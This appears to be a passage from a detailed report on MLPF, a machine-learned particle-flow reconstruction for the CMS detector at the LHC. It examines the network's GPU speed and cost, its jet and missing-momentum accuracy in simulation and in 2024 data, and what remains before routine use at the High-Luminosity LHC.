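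The CLIC figure of 2 milliseconds per event is a throughput, while the 20 milliseconds in the CMS test is a latency. In the CLIC test, the GPU received 16 events together and averaged 2 milliseconds per event, so the batch took about 32 milliseconds, and even the first event may not have been ready after 2 milliseconds.

If the CMS test machine ran only PF, its 64 threads would complete 64/0.11, or about 580, events per second. An L4 that processed one event at a time in 20 milliseconds would complete 50 per second. To match the 64 threads, it would have to process about 12 events at once without slowing down. The low GPU utilisation suggests that it could handle several, but the developers have not published measurements of how latency changes under heavier load.

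The GPU's load in the test was probably light, because the threads belonged to reconstruction jobs, which spend most of their time on other steps such as tracking. At 2.11 seconds per event, 64 threads would send the GPU about 30 events per second. Each event spends 20 milliseconds in the MLPF step, so on average fewer than one would be there at any moment. This may be another reason why utilisation was only 5–10%. The 20 milliseconds may also have been measured on a GPU with little else to do, and events might have to wait if many threads needed it at once.

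A test of full-node throughput would run as many threads as the machine can handle, with and without the GPU, and count the completed events. The published test used 64 of the 144 available threads. More active threads would compete for memory and the processor's shared resources, which can slow both methods. The count would also include indirect effects. For example, if MLPF produced more particles than PF, the later programs that suppress pileup and build jets would have more to process.

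### Cost and energy

A GPU costs money and uses electricity, so higher throughput does not automatically make reconstruction cheaper. In the 5% example, a server with a GPU processes 4.3% more events than one without. If the GPU raises the price of the server by more than 4.3%, CMS gets fewer events for its money.

The same reasoning applies to energy. Suppose a server uses 800 watts and adding a GPU lets it complete 4.3% more events. The energy per event falls only if the GPU adds less than about 34 watts on average, including what it uses while idle. The L4 is designed for power-efficient inference in data centres, but the developers report no measurements of power or cost, so whether MLPF saves energy or money is unknown.

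A single server used so little of the GPU's capacity that several servers could share one GPU and split its cost. But each event would then have to travel over a network to reach the GPU, and the published timings do not include that transfer. If a computing centre already owns GPUs that would otherwise be idle, CMS would pay mainly for the extra electricity.

### Steady run times and work moved off the CPU

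Besides reporting the ratio of 5.5, the developers compared the two methods event by event. MLPF took nearly the same time for every event, including those that were slow for PF. The ratio would therefore be about 15 for an event that takes PF 300 milliseconds and 3 for one that takes PF 60 milliseconds.

PF slows down when crowded regions produce large blocks. MLPF performs the same sequence of calculations however the elements are arranged, so only their number affects the amount of work. Even their number had little effect on runtime in the test, probably because the GPU had so much spare capacity. The developers partly attribute this to FlashAttention.

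Steady run times make it easier to predict how much computing a data set will need. They also reduce the risk that one difficult event holds up a job after its other threads have finished. However, the run time of the rest of the reconstruction still varies from event to event, and MLPF does not affect how long tracking takes. Offline work has no deadline for individual events, so the average run time matters more than the spread.

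The stronger argument is that MLPF moves work off the CPU. CMS has already moved 35% of the work in its High-Level Trigger to GPUs. Amdahl's law predicts a 54% gain from this if the transferred work no longer takes any CPU time, and CMS achieved 55%. The savings from several steps add up, so no single step has to account for a large share of the work.

Speeding up PF would make little difference today, but PF could limit the speed of a reconstruction that runs mostly on GPUs. Suppose again that PF takes 5% of the time, and that CMS uses GPUs to make everything else ten times faster. The other steps would then take 9.5% of the original time and PF would still take 5%, about a third of the new total. The whole reconstruction would be 6.9 times as fast as before. Replacing PF with MLPF as well would make it 9.6 times as fast, a further 39% gain.

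Such a change would also give CMS access to more computers. Many supercomputers get most of their computing power from GPUs, which PF cannot use. Pata argues in his essay that particle physics needs all available computing resources, including GPUs and supercomputers, to handle the amount of data. In the CMS announcement, he describes the goal as getting more information out of the data at lower cost. For CMS, being able to run on GPU-based supercomputers may matter more than saving 90 milliseconds per event.

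### Room for further speed

The developers have not yet optimised MLPF much for speed. A CPU thread currently sends an event to the GPU and waits for the result. With asynchronous execution, it could do other work in the meantime. In the 5% example, this could raise the total gain from 4.3% to at most 5.3%, though the thread would still have to prepare the data and convert the output into particles.

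Batching, or sending several events to the network together, would use more of the GPU's capacity. In the CLIC study, Pata and colleagues needed many events per batch to keep the GPU fully busy. However, the first event in a batch has to wait for the others. Events also differ in size, and a simple batch pads the smaller ones with empty elements to match the largest. Padding an event from 5,000 to 6,000 elements increases the number of pairs by 44%, which could offset part of the time saved by batching. Grouping events of similar size reduces the padding.

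Two other methods reduce the computing resources the network itself needs. Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits, which reduces memory use and speeds up arithmetic on suitable hardware. So far, MLPF uses reduced precision only for attention. Pruning removes parameters that have little effect on the output. Both methods can change the particles the network reconstructs, so the developers would have to repeat their accuracy tests on the faster version.

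PF could become faster too. The 9-millisecond baseline in the CLIC paper shows how much optimisation can speed up a rule-based program, and Pata and colleagues expected that further work could significantly improve both kinds of algorithm. If CMS reduced PF from 110 to 55 milliseconds and the network stayed the same, MLPF's speed advantage would fall to a factor of 2.75.

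## How accurate is it on simulated collisions?

In simulation, MLPF measures jet momentum 10–20% more precisely than PF for jets between 30 and 100 GeV, and it finds more of the neutral hadrons. The two methods perform about equally on most other measures, but MLPF reconstructs more events with very large missing transverse momentum. To compare them, the developers ran the CMS offline software with each method on simulated test events and checked the output against the true particles from PYTHIA.

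### Matching reconstructed particles to true ones

A reconstructed particle carries no label showing which true particle it came from, so the developers match the two lists by direction. They define the distance between two directions as:

ΔR = √[(Δη)² + (Δφ)²]

The matching program finds the closest pair of one true and one reconstructed particle, removes both from the lists, and repeats this until no remaining pair is closer than 0.15. Efficiency is the fraction of true particles that are matched, and the misidentification rate is the fraction of reconstructed particles that are unmatched. For example, if four true particles lead to five reconstructed ones and three pairs are matched, the efficiency is 75% and the misidentification rate is 40%.

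Only particles with a pT above 1 GeV count, because softer ones seldom leave a usable signal. The developers also tried other distance limits. A much smaller limit would reject correct particles whose directions are slightly off, and a much larger one would pair particles that merely belong to the same jet. Even a limit of 0.15 allows some accidental matches. A circle of that radius covers 14% of the area of a standard jet, so a false particle in a jet can easily land near a true particle that the reconstruction missed.

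The definition sets no condition on energy either. If MLPF reconstructs a 12 GeV neutron as a 6 GeV particle in the right direction, the neutron counts as found.

Pileup would distort this test, because the truth lists only particles from the collision of interest and every correctly reconstructed pileup particle would count as misidentified. Mokhtar tested the 2025 version of the network on top quark events without pileup. The 2026 particle results probably come from such events too. If so, they don't show how well MLPF finds individual particles in events with pileup.

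### Results for each kind of particle

Neutral hadrons show the clearest improvement. *Full event interpretation with machine-learning-based particle-flow reconstruction in the CMS detector* reports a generally higher efficiency for MLPF than for PF, but describes MLPF's misidentification rate as lower in the plot caption and the same in the summary. The cautious reading is that MLPF finds more neutral hadrons without reporting more false ones.

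Lowering the probability threshold, for example from 0.5 to 0.3, would raise both the efficiency and the misidentification rate, so efficiencies should be compared at the same misidentification rate. A higher efficiency at the same rate means the network separates real neutral hadrons from false ones better than PF does.

The results for photons and charged hadrons are harder to interpret because MLPF finds more of both, but slightly more of the particles it reconstructs don't match a true one. It may be better at recognising these particles, or it may only be less strict. To find out, the developers would have to vary the threshold until both methods had the same misidentification rate and then compare their efficiencies, as they did for the first version in 2021.

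MLPF mistakes some low-momentum electrons for charged hadrons. PF has boosted decision trees built to tell them apart, while MLPF has to learn the difference from general track and cluster measurements. MLPF's inputs include muon-chamber hits for possible muons but nothing comparable for electrons, which may partly explain the error. The error hardly affects jets, because a 5 GeV track adds about 5 GeV under either label, but it could affect measurements that rely on low-momentum electrons. The two methods perform similarly for muons.

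### Removing pileup with PUPPI

To measure jets under realistic conditions, the developers used events with 55 to 75 pileup collisions. They had to remove the energy from these collisions before grouping the particles into jets, and for both methods they did this with PUPPI (pileup per particle identification).

Charged particles are the easy part. Their tracks show which collision they came from, so PUPPI discards those from pileup. For each neutral particle, it looks at nearby charged particles from the collision of interest. Particles in a jet travel close together, whereas pileup spreads soft particles widely, so a neutral particle with energetic charged neighbours probably belongs to the jet. The CMS version expresses this as a number:

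α = ln Σ (pT / ΔR)²

The sum runs over the charged neighbours, and ΔR is each one's distance from the neutral particle. A photon whose only charged neighbour has 20 GeV and is 0.1 away has an α of 10.6, compared with 2.4 if that neighbour has 1 GeV and is 0.3 away. PUPPI compares each α with the values typical of pileup in the same event and converts the result into a weight between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the particle's momentum by that weight, so a 10 GeV neutral hadron with a weight of 0.8 adds 8 GeV to its jet. Beyond the tracker's range, PUPPI cannot single out charged particles, so it uses all neighbours.

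PUPPI is the standard method in Run 3. *Physics Objects in CMS Run 3* (Seidel, 2026) reports that PUPPI leaves almost no pileup energy in jets on average, so the separate correction that CMS used to apply is largely unnecessary.

### Calibrating the jets

After PUPPI, the anti-kT algorithm builds the jets by gathering particles around the most energetic ones, out to a distance of 0.4 for standard jets. The developers compare each jet with the corresponding true jet, which contains the true particles except neutrinos. The jet response is the reconstructed jet's transverse momentum (pT) divided by the true jet's. A jet with a true pT of 50 GeV and a reconstructed pT of 46 GeV has a response of 0.92.

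Both methods can be wrong on average, and a correction can remove this error. To calculate the correction, the developers matched the three most energetic true jets in each multijet event to reconstructed jets within a distance of 0.2. They kept only events in which the software had located the main collision to within 2 millimetres along the beam. They divided the jets into groups by direction and true pT and calculated the median response of each group. If the median is 0.92, the correction multiplies the momentum by 1/0.92, or 1.087. The correction changes gradually between the centres of the groups.

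The developers corrected PF and MLPF separately, so neither gained an advantage from a better average response. The remaining difference is in the spread of the responses. To measure it, the developers fitted a bell curve to the responses from each method and divided the curve's width by its mean, which gives the jet energy resolution.

A fitted bell curve mainly describes typical jets. If one jet in a thousand loses half its momentum, the curve's width barely changes. The resolution also leaves out any jet whose direction is so wrong that it has no match. A method can therefore have a better resolution and still make large errors more often.

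### How large the improvement is

For jets with a pT between 30 and 100 GeV, the resolution is 10–20% better with MLPF than with PF. The developers found this improvement in both top quark and multijet events, though CERN's announcement and the paper's abstract mention it only for top quark events.

The percentage improvements are relative. If PF has a resolution of 15% and MLPF improves it by 15%, the new resolution is 0.85 × 15% = 12.75%. For a 40 GeV jet, this would reduce the typical error from 6 GeV to 5.1 GeV.

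Better jet resolution could make it easier to detect W bosons, which have a mass of about 80 GeV and often decay into two jets. At a fixed angle between the jets, the calculated mass is proportional to the square root of the product of their momenta. If both jets have the same relative error and the errors are independent, the relative error on the mass is smaller by a factor of √2. A jet resolution of 15% therefore gives a mass error of 8.5 GeV, and 12.75% gives 7.2 GeV. With the smaller error, physicists could search for the W in a mass range 15% narrower, with about 15% less background. For a small signal on a smooth background, this would improve sensitivity about as much as collecting 18% more data.

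*Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026), a review for the May 2026 Large Hadron Collider Physics conference, gives a higher figure of up to about 25% better resolution in top quark events at intermediate pT. It cites the same CMS paper and contains no new measurement. "Up to" may refer to the best single point, while the developers' range covers a whole interval. The plot is also hard to read precisely because CMS drew the ratio of the two resolutions on an axis from 0.5 to 1.5, where the difference between 20% and 25% is one twentieth of the height.

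The difference could also come from the choice of baseline. If MLPF's resolution is 20% smaller than PF's, PF's is 25% larger than MLPF's (1/0.8 = 1.25). The developers' figure of 10–20% is safer to quote.

Giacalone and the developers agree that the advantage shrinks at high momentum. The developers attribute this to the small number of energetic jets in the training data. They suggest that physicists who study very energetic jets could train the network further on events containing them. But more training may not restore the whole advantage, because the HCAL cannot separate charged from neutral hadrons in jets above 200–300 GeV.

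According to Seidel, the networks CMS uses to identify the type of quark behind a jet can also estimate the jet's momentum, which improves the resolution by up to 20%. Such a network alone could improve a resolution of 15% to 12%, and a further 15% improvement from MLPF would bring it to 10.2%. But the two methods may correct some of the same errors, in which case the combined resolution would stay closer to 12%. The published comparison doesn't include these networks, so physicists who already use them may gain less from MLPF than the reported 10–20%.

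### Why jets improve without jet training

MLPF's loss function compares individual particles and has no term for jets. CERN's newsletter attributes the jet improvement purely to more accurate reconstruction of particles, especially neutral hadrons. A jet's momentum is the sum of its particles' momenta, so if the reconstruction finds a neutral hadron in one jet but misses it in an identical jet, the two get different momenta. Calibration can correct for the average momentum lost this way, but not for whether a particular jet is missing a particle.

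A rough calculation suggests that finding more neutral hadrons is only part of the explanation. Suppose a 50 GeV jet contains one neutral hadron of 5 GeV, and the reconstruction finds it with probability p. The resulting spread in the jet's momentum is:

σ = 5 GeV × √[p(1 − p)]

Raising the efficiency from 80% to 90% reduces this spread from 2.0 to 1.5 GeV. If the jet's total error was 7 GeV, it falls to about 6.9 GeV, an improvement of only 2%, because the squares of independent errors add. For a 15% improvement, the network would have to remove independent errors of about 3.7 GeV.

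The rest of the improvement probably comes from measuring energy more accurately and less often counting it twice or assigning it to false particles. The developers could measure the contribution of neutral hadrons directly by building jets from the machine-learned algorithm's neutral hadrons and PF's other particles.

Although the network was never given jets, its training was not entirely independent of them, either, because the developers checked how the √pT factor in its loss function affected jets.

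### Missing transverse momentum and forward jets

For most events, PF and MLPF give similar missing transverse momentum. MLPF gives very large values somewhat more often, in both top quark and multijet events.

The multijet result is more worrying. Top quark events often contain energetic neutrinos, so large missing transverse momentum can be real. In multijet events, it comes only from secondary processes, such as a bottom quark decaying into a neutrino and other particles, or from reconstruction errors. The true particles are the same for both methods, so the extra events in MLPF's tail point to reconstruction errors. Physicists searching for invisible particles look at these rare events with large missing transverse momentum. If MLPF loses 200 GeV from one energetic jet, the event can look as if an unseen particle carried that momentum away.

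The harder tail is compatible with the better jet resolution, because the resolution describes typical jets at moderate momentum, while a single large error anywhere in the detector can put an event in the tail. The scarcity of energetic particles in the training data may contribute to both the harder tail and the shrinking advantage in jet resolution. Earlier CMS versions of MLPF had the same weakness.

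The comparison used missing transverse momentum without the usual corrections for jet energies, so it is less complete than the jet test. CMS also filters out events with suspicious values. These filters catch more than 85–90% of false cases and wrongly reject fewer than one good event in a thousand, but physicists designed them for failures of the detector and the existing software, and MLPF may fail in different ways.

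Another CMS network, DeepMET, gives each reconstructed particle its own weight when adding up the momenta. Seidel reports that it improves the resolution of missing transverse momentum by 10–30%. The developers suggest using MLPF's particles as input for such methods. That could improve results for typical events, but a separate test would be needed to show whether it also removes the harder tail.

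MLPF also has mixed results for forward jets, which lie close to the beam line and outside the tracker's range. Compared with PF, it has about the same jet resolution and finds fewer of the true jets, but a larger share of the jets it reports are real. The lower efficiency matters most when a measurement needs several forward jets. For example, a method that finds 90% of forward jets finds both jets of a pair only 81% of the time.

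The balance between missed and false jets depends partly on the probability threshold. In July 2025, Mokhtar reported the opposite tendency for individual neutral hadrons in the forward region, where the network found more than PF but also produced slightly more false ones. He attributed this to a looser threshold. The developers did not tune the 2026 version for this region because the upgraded detector will have a new forward calorimeter and a tracker that reaches closer to the beam line.

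### Is the comparison fair?

The 2026 jet comparison is fairer than the one from 2025. In 2025, Mokhtar used PUPPI for PF but mostly the network's own pileup predictions for MLPF. The jets had no energy corrections, and the limit for matching them to true jets was 0.4 instead of 0.2. MLPF's jets were comparable to PF's, but because the pileup methods differed, the effect of particle reconstruction could not be separated from that of pileup removal.

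Some of the remaining choices probably favour PF. Physicists have refined PF's rules for more than a decade, while MLPF's developers did not optimise its thresholds for deciding whether a particle exists and what type it is. CMS also optimised PUPPI for Run 3 when PF supplied its particles. Tuning PUPPI to MLPF's output might give better jets.

MLPF has an advantage on the test events because they closely resemble its training events. The similar results for top quark and multijet events show that the improvement is not confined to one process, but they don't show how MLPF would handle an unfamiliar one. A stronger test would use a process absent from the training data, or another event generator that turns quarks into jets slightly differently.

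Both methods had a stable jet resolution between 55 and 75 pileup collisions. The training data contained no events with 1 to 54 pileup collisions, although the number of collisions per crossing falls as the beams lose protons. The network will probably work in that range, since it was trained on events on both sides of it, but these tests did not cover it.

The simulation is the largest uncertainty. For data from Run 2, the previous data-taking period, Seidel reports that CMS had to make the simulated jet resolution 10 ± 4% worse to match real jets. That correction is as large as the lower end of MLPF's improvement. If the same 10% applied to both methods, PF's resolution would go from 15% in simulation to 16.5% in real data, and MLPF's from 12.75% to 14.0%, leaving the relative advantage unchanged. But MLPF learned its corrections from simulated particles and may rely on details that are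 wrong in the simulation. If its resolution were 25% worse in real data, it would be 15.9%, and MLPF would lose most of its advantage over PF.

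## Does it work on real collisions, and is it ready for routine use?

MLPF runs on recorded collisions and produces jets much like PF's. However, the developers have tested it on only a small sample of mostly energetic jets, and that test could not confirm the improvement found in simulation. CMS has not announced any plan to use MLPF routinely.

### The 2024 sample

The developers took a sample of events that CMS recorded in 2024 and reconstructed each one twice on the same machine, once with PF on the CPU and once with MLPF on the GPU. The sample's integrated luminosity, a measure of how many collisions it represents, is 375 inverse picobarns.

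Physicists express how likely a process is as an area, called its cross section, which they measure in barns. A barn is 10⁻²⁸ square metres, roughly the area a large atomic nucleus presents to an approaching particle, and a picobarn is a trillionth of that. Multiplying the cross section by the luminosity gives the expected number of occurrences, so a process with a cross section of 1 picobarn would occur about 375 times in this sample.

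The cross section for two protons to break up when they meet is about 80 billion picobarns, so the sample represents about 30 trillion collisions. That is four to five hours of running at the LHC's peak rate of nearly two billion collisions per second. CMS gives 123,000 inverse picobarns for its 2024 data in a plot of trigger efficiency, so the test used about 0.3% of that year's collisions.

The High-Level Trigger had saved these events because they contained one jet with a pT above 125 GeV and another above 45 GeV, with a combined mass of more than 1,200 GeV. When the jets' own masses are small, the combined mass m depends on their momenta and the angles between them:

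m² = 2 × pT1 × pT2 × (cosh Δη − cos Δφ)

Two jets that leave in opposite directions at right angles to the beam need 600 GeV each to reach 1,200 GeV. Two opposite jets of 125 GeV must be about 4.5 apart in η to reach it, for example at 2.25 and −2.25. The trigger therefore favoured jets that were unusually energetic or far apart.

After the full reconstruction, the developers kept events with at least two jets above 60 GeV in the region covered by the tracker. The jets also had to be at least 2.7 radians (155 degrees) apart around the beam. The 60 GeV minimum is higher than the trigger's 45 GeV because the trigger measures jets less precisely and misses some just above its threshold.

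The developers also removed events with known detector noise, as well as jets with an implausible number of particles or mix of charged and neutral energy. Physicists make similar selections in ordinary analyses, but these may have hidden some of the worst errors of either algorithm.

### Why unbalanced jets reveal measurement errors

The developers compared three distributions: the corrected pT of the most energetic jet, the missing transverse momentum and the dijet asymmetry. The asymmetry measures how unequal the two leading jets are:

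A = (pT1 − pT2) / (pT1 + pT2)

If a collision produces exactly two jets, they must have equal and opposite transverse momenta, so the asymmetry A should be zero. Suppose both jets really have 200 GeV, but the reconstruction gives 210 and 190 GeV. The asymmetry is 20/400, or 0.05, and comes entirely from measurement errors. Physicists can therefore use the asymmetry to study jet resolution without knowing any jet's true momentum. ATLAS, the other large general-purpose experiment at the LHC, used the same principle in *Jet energy resolution in proton-proton collisions at sqrt(s) = 7 TeV* (2012).

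For small, independent errors, the spread of the asymmetry is the relative jet resolution divided by √2. A resolution of 10% gives a spread of 0.071. If MLPF improved the resolution by 15%, to 8.5%, the spread would fall to 0.060.

Real collisions often produce additional jets, which upset the balance even when the detector measures everything perfectly. If this effect alone caused a spread of 0.10, the total spread would be 0.122 with PF and 0.117 with MLPF, because the squares of independent spreads add. A 15% improvement in resolution would then narrow the asymmetry distribution by only about 5%.

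*Determination of Jet Energy Calibration and Transverse Momentum Resolution in CMS* (2011) describes CMS's standard way to deal with this. Physicists repeat the measurement with tighter and tighter limits on the momentum of the third jet, then extrapolate to an event with no third jet. They also subtract the imbalance that remains between the true jets in simulation. *Jet energy scale and resolution in the CMS experiment in pp collisions* (2016) used the method on later data to calculate how much the resolution differs between real collisions and simulation.

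The developers have not published such an extrapolation for MLPF, so its jet resolution in real data remains unknown. They found consistent asymmetry distributions for PF and MLPF, which rules out a large loss of resolution with MLPF but not a modest difference in either direction. A modest difference would be hard to see in the CMS plots, which show the number of events on a logarithmic scale. The axis for the ratio between the two methods runs from 0 to 2, so a 5% difference takes up only one fortieth of it.

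The asymmetry A would also stay the same if MLPF measured every jet's pT 2% too high, because the error would affect both jets equally. The pT distribution of the leading jet would change, however, because energetic jets are much rarer than soft ones. If the number of jets above a given pT falls with the fifth power of that pT, a 2% overestimate produces about 10% more jets above any chosen value. The developers found the pT distributions comparable too, so the two methods measure jet momentum on nearly the same scale.

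The 2025 test was less informative because Mokhtar showed only the asymmetry and missing transverse momentum, without correcting the jet energies. He cautioned that further conclusions would require much more data and detailed checks against simulation.

### What two algorithms can reveal about each other

Real events have no list of true particles, so the test can show where PF and MLPF disagree but not which is right. It also cannot reveal errors they share. Both start from the same tracks and clusters, so if tracking misses a pion, neither has its track. If a detector calibration error makes all ECAL energies too low, both methods may give nearly the same wrong jet momentum.

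The trigger also selected events using jets reconstructed by a fast version of PF. Suppose a jet has a true pT of 120 GeV, and the trigger keeps the event if it measures 127 GeV but rejects it if it measures 118 GeV. In the saved event, the offline version of PF is likely to repeat part of the upward error, while MLPF may not, which could produce small differences between PF and MLPF close to the trigger's limits. The test also excludes any event that PF in the trigger missed but MLPF would have found.

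The momentum range is a more serious limitation. The 10–20% improvement in simulation applies to jets between 30 and 100 GeV, but the trigger required the leading jet to have more than 125 GeV. The second jet could fall between 60 and 100 GeV, but then the pair would not be well balanced. Even a 125 GeV leading jet and a 100 GeV second jet have an asymmetry of 0.11. MLPF's advantage shrinks for energetic jets in simulation, so the similar results from the two methods are roughly as expected. They don't test the improvement at lower momentum, which has been shown only in simulation.

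CMS could test that improvement with events in which a jet recoils against a Z boson that decays into two muons. The tracker measures the muons precisely, so if the Z boson has a pT of 50 GeV, the jet should also have about 50 GeV. The muons can activate the trigger on their own, so the test would avoid the 125 GeV limit and would not need PF jets to select events. CMS already uses the balance between jets and Z bosons or photons to calibrate jet energies.

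The results for missing transverse momentum are less favourable to MLPF. Large values were somewhat more common with MLPF than with PF, and since both methods processed the same collisions, the difference must come from the reconstruction. We cannot tell from the data alone which method was wrong in a particular event, but the simulated multijet events suggest that it was MLPF. Large values were also more common with MLPF in simulation, which suggests that the network does not behave completely differently on real collisions.

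### Does the network let the data speak for itself?

Eric Wulff, one of the developers of MLPF, argued in the CMS Collaboration's announcement that the network "reduces human bias in reconstruction" by learning from simulated collisions.

Nobody programmed MLPF with rules for how close a track must be to a cluster, or how much excess energy suggests a neutral hadron. It can also use details for which PF has no rule, such as the width of a cluster in each calorimeter layer.

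The second half is misleading because the training uses no recorded collisions. Every correct answer comes from PYTHIA and Geant4, which both contain human assumptions. PYTHIA cannot calculate from first principles how quarks turn into hadrons, so it uses a model with adjustable numbers, for which CMS chose a set of values called CP5. Geant4 relies on approximate models of how hadrons break up atomic nuclei. The developers made further choices when they defined the target, mixed three kinds of collision and gave energetic particles more weight in the loss.

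An error in the simulation can therefore become an error in the reconstruction. In an earlier example, a certain kind of cluster contained an 8 GeV neutral particle as often as an 18 GeV one, and the network learned to predict 12 GeV. If the 8 GeV particle were three times as common as the 18 GeV one in real collisions, the best prediction by the same measure would be 9.8 GeV, but the network would still output 12 GeV, which is 22% too high. The network cannot detect from the cluster alone that its training examples had the wrong proportions.

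PF also depends on simulation, though less than MLPF does. Physicists determined its calorimeter corrections from simulated neutral kaons, and the standard corrections to its jet energies also start from simulation. But PF has a limited number of constants that physicists can check separately, and some of them, such as the calorimeter resolution for pions, were measured in a test beam. In MLPF, the influence of the simulation is spread over 5.1 million parameters, and test-beam results can affect them only indirectly, by improving the simulation.

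Calibration on real data can correct the average jet momentum from either method. If jets opposite a 50 GeV Z boson measure 48 GeV on average in data but 50 GeV in simulation, physicists can multiply the jet momenta measured in data by 50/48, or about 1.042. *Full event interpretation with machine-learning-based particle-flow reconstruction in the CMS detector* describes this kind of correction as a general option, but its comparison of PF and MLPF used only corrections from simulation.

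Correcting the average jet momentum cannot restore lost precision. If MLPF's jets vary more in real data than in simulation, physicists normally add random variation to the simulated jets until the two agree. This makes the simulation more realistic but does not make the measurements of real jets more precise. Correcting a jet's total momentum also leaves its list of particles unchanged, including any neutral hadron misidentified as a photon, so later programs that use the individual particles need their own checks.

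### How the network fits into the CMS software

The developers train the network with PyTorch, a machine-learning library used mostly from Python, but the CMS reconstruction is written mainly in C++. The ONNX file allows the reconstruction to run the network without PyTorch. MLPF's particles have the same format as PF's, so CMS can save the results in its usual analysis formats, and physicists could try MLPF in an existing analysis without rewriting it.

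To keep the memory savings of FlashAttention, the developers export attention as a single combined operation, and ONNX Runtime must have a version of that operation for the chip in use. It currently has one for Nvidia GPUs of the Ampere generation (introduced in 2020) and later. Versions for Intel GPUs exist only in Intel's own editions of the software. The developers have tested inference on Intel CPUs and on Nvidia GPUs of the newer Ada Lovelace generation, but not on AMD GPUs or ARM processors.

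Software support is still improving. A 2026 code change, onnxruntime's *Support Attention(24)-CUDA and disjoint from contrib op*, connected FlashAttention to the attention operation in the official ONNX standard. Previously, using FlashAttention had required non-standard additions to ONNX Runtime. A standard operation could make future exports of MLPF simpler and easier to maintain. But the change applies only to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so it does not help a computing centre with AMD cards.

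Running the same event twice on the same GPU gives identical particles, because the network uses no random numbers during inference. Results from a CPU and a GPU agree only within numerical precision. Rounding could in principle put a probability at 0.5001 on one chip and 0.4999 on another, so that a particle appears in only one of the results. The developers saw no differences that affected the physics. CMS would still have to monitor such differences in routine use, because it processes data at many computing centres with different hardware.

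### What remains before production

To use MLPF in an analysis, physicists would need to reconstruct both real and simulated events with it, and the results would have to agree. The developers state that this comparison must come before production. So far, their published plots from real data compare MLPF with PF but don't include simulated events. A convincing test would also need other kinds of events, including those with Z bosons, photons, top quarks and taus, as well as many more collisions to reveal rare errors.

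The programs that refine electrons and muons after the PF step take PF particles as input, and CMS has not retuned them for MLPF. In simulation, the two methods perform almost identically for isolated, energetic electrons, but the developers have left a detailed study of isolated electrons and muons for later. Z boson decays would again provide a check in real data, because the combined mass of the two electrons or muons should be close to 91 GeV. The networks that identify the quark behind a jet may also need retraining, because they were trained on PF particles.

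The model needs more training examples of rare and very energetic particles. CERN lists covering the full range of momenta among the main challenges, particularly for "boosted" particles, which move so fast that their decay products overlap. More examples might also reduce the errors that lead to large missing transverse momentum, but the developers have not shown how many more events they would need.

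The detector also changes over time. Radiation gradually makes the ECAL crystals less transparent, and individual channels can fail. Calibration corrects for much of this before the network receives its input, but a dead region still changes the pattern of clusters. The developers trained MLPF on simulated 2023 conditions and tested it on simulated and real events from 2024. This test is encouraging but covers only a small part of Run 3.

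CMS could train one network for all years or a separate one for each period. Retraining is quick, but every new network could have slightly different errors and would need new jet corrections and checks.

Physicists also need ways to investigate mistakes. When they trace an error in PF, they can change the rule responsible. With MLPF, they could look for something the badly reconstructed events have in common, such as the part of the detector involved, and add similar events to the training data. But retraining adjusts all the parameters, so fixing one error can introduce another. CERN calls for clear diagnostic tools so that the rest of the collaboration can trust the network.

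To reproduce a result years later, physicists would also need a record of which network file produced the particles, as well as which software release. The MLPF module in the CMS source code loads its ONNX file by name, and an older release defaults to a file dated 16 November 2021, when the developers were still training a graph network to copy PF's output. Anyone who switched on MLPF in that release without changing the file would get a network with a different design from the 2026 transformer, although both are called MLPF.

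Access to GPUs is the remaining practical obstacle. MLPF takes seconds per event on a CPU thread, so CMS would have to send MLPF jobs to computing centres with suitable GPUs and reserve time on them. CERN lists GPU allocation among the questions to settle before large-scale use.

### Where CMS stands at the end of 2026

MLPF is part of the CMS software and has processed a test sample. This is what "deployed and tested" within a collider experiment means in CERN's newsletter, not that CMS already uses MLPF routinely. According to the same article, broader validation must come before full deployment.

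CMS had not publicly announced a decision to adopt MLPF by early December 2026. In his conference review, published in November, Giacalone still places it among proof-of-concept or research efforts for the High-Luminosity LHC, rather than with methods already in production, such as the networks that search for unusual events in the CMS trigger. CMS could use MLPF to reprocess its Run 3 data, but the developers describe the High-Luminosity LHC as their main goal.

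Mokhtar, Pata and Rovere (2025), in *Integration and validation of ML-based particle flow (MLPF) in Phase-2 TICL reconstruction*, proposed a two-year project towards that goal, which would connect the network to the reconstruction software for the upgraded detector. They said the work had not yet begun. They had the equivalent of 0.8 full-time staff available and asked for one additional research fellow.

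Meanwhile, CMS continues to develop particle flow for the upgrade by other means. In *Particle Flow reconstruction for CMS phase 2*, Hinzmann (July 2026) announced new ways to link detector signals and resolve ambiguous cases under extreme pileup. His summary does not mention MLPF.

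## Would it help when the upgrade multiplies the collisions?

The developers intend MLPF mainly for the High-Luminosity LHC (HL-LHC), a collider upgrade that will raise the average pileup in CMS from about 63 to as many as 200 collisions per crossing. MLPF could help there because it runs on GPUs and physicists can retrain it for a new detector. But CMS has not published results for MLPF at a pileup of 200 with the upgraded detector, and tracking will probably account for much more of the extra computing than the PF step.

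### The upgraded collider and detector

The HL-LHC should be operating in mid-2030, according to *SPECTRUM* (2026), a European plan for research computing. *The U.S. CMS HL-LHC R&D Strategic Plan* (2023) projects that the collider will run into the early 2040s and collect more than ten times the data that the LHC had collected by 2023. In a typical crossing, the software will have to build around 10,000 tracks from around 100,000 tracker hits, according to *A heterogeneous and vectorized sequence for the HL-LHC full tracking reconstruction* (Vourliotis, 2026).

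CMS will replace the whole tracker and the calorimeters at both ends of the detector. The new tracker will have smaller sensors and reach to within about 2 degrees of the beam (η = 4), compared with 9 degrees now. At the ends, a high-granularity calorimeter will record cascades in fine segments and measure precisely when the signals arrive, according to *TICL* (Redjeb, 2026). The timing is useful because the collisions in one crossing happen at slightly different moments.

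These changes give particle flow more information, and PF and MLPF could identify charged particles up to η = 4 instead of η = 2.5. However, the upgraded detector will have about 15 times as many readout channels, so each event will take more computing to simulate and reconstruct, as Pérez-Calero Yzquierdo (2025) reported in *The Evolution of the CMS Computing Model towards the HL-LHC*.

### Computing needs and a flat budget

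With its present computing model and no software improvements, CMS would need about ten times as much computing in the first HL-LHC run as in Run 3. That need would double in the following run, according to Ellis (2026) in *CMS transfer rate estimates in Run-4*. *SPECTRUM* reports a projected need for about 1.5 exabytes (1.5 million terabytes) of disk space by the mid-2030s. CMS plans to generate 125 billion simulated events a year in the first run and 160 billion in the second, according to *Open LHC Monte Carlo Event Generation* (2026).

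Planners assume a flat budget, so the extra capacity has to come from cheaper hardware or more efficient software. If the same money bought 15% more computing each year, capacity would be 2.3 times as large after six years, and software would have to make up the remaining factor of more than four. But Pérez-Calero Yzquierdo saw signs in 2025 that this growth was slowing, and *Open LHC Monte Carlo Event Generation* warns of volatile hardware prices as AI companies buy more chips and memory.

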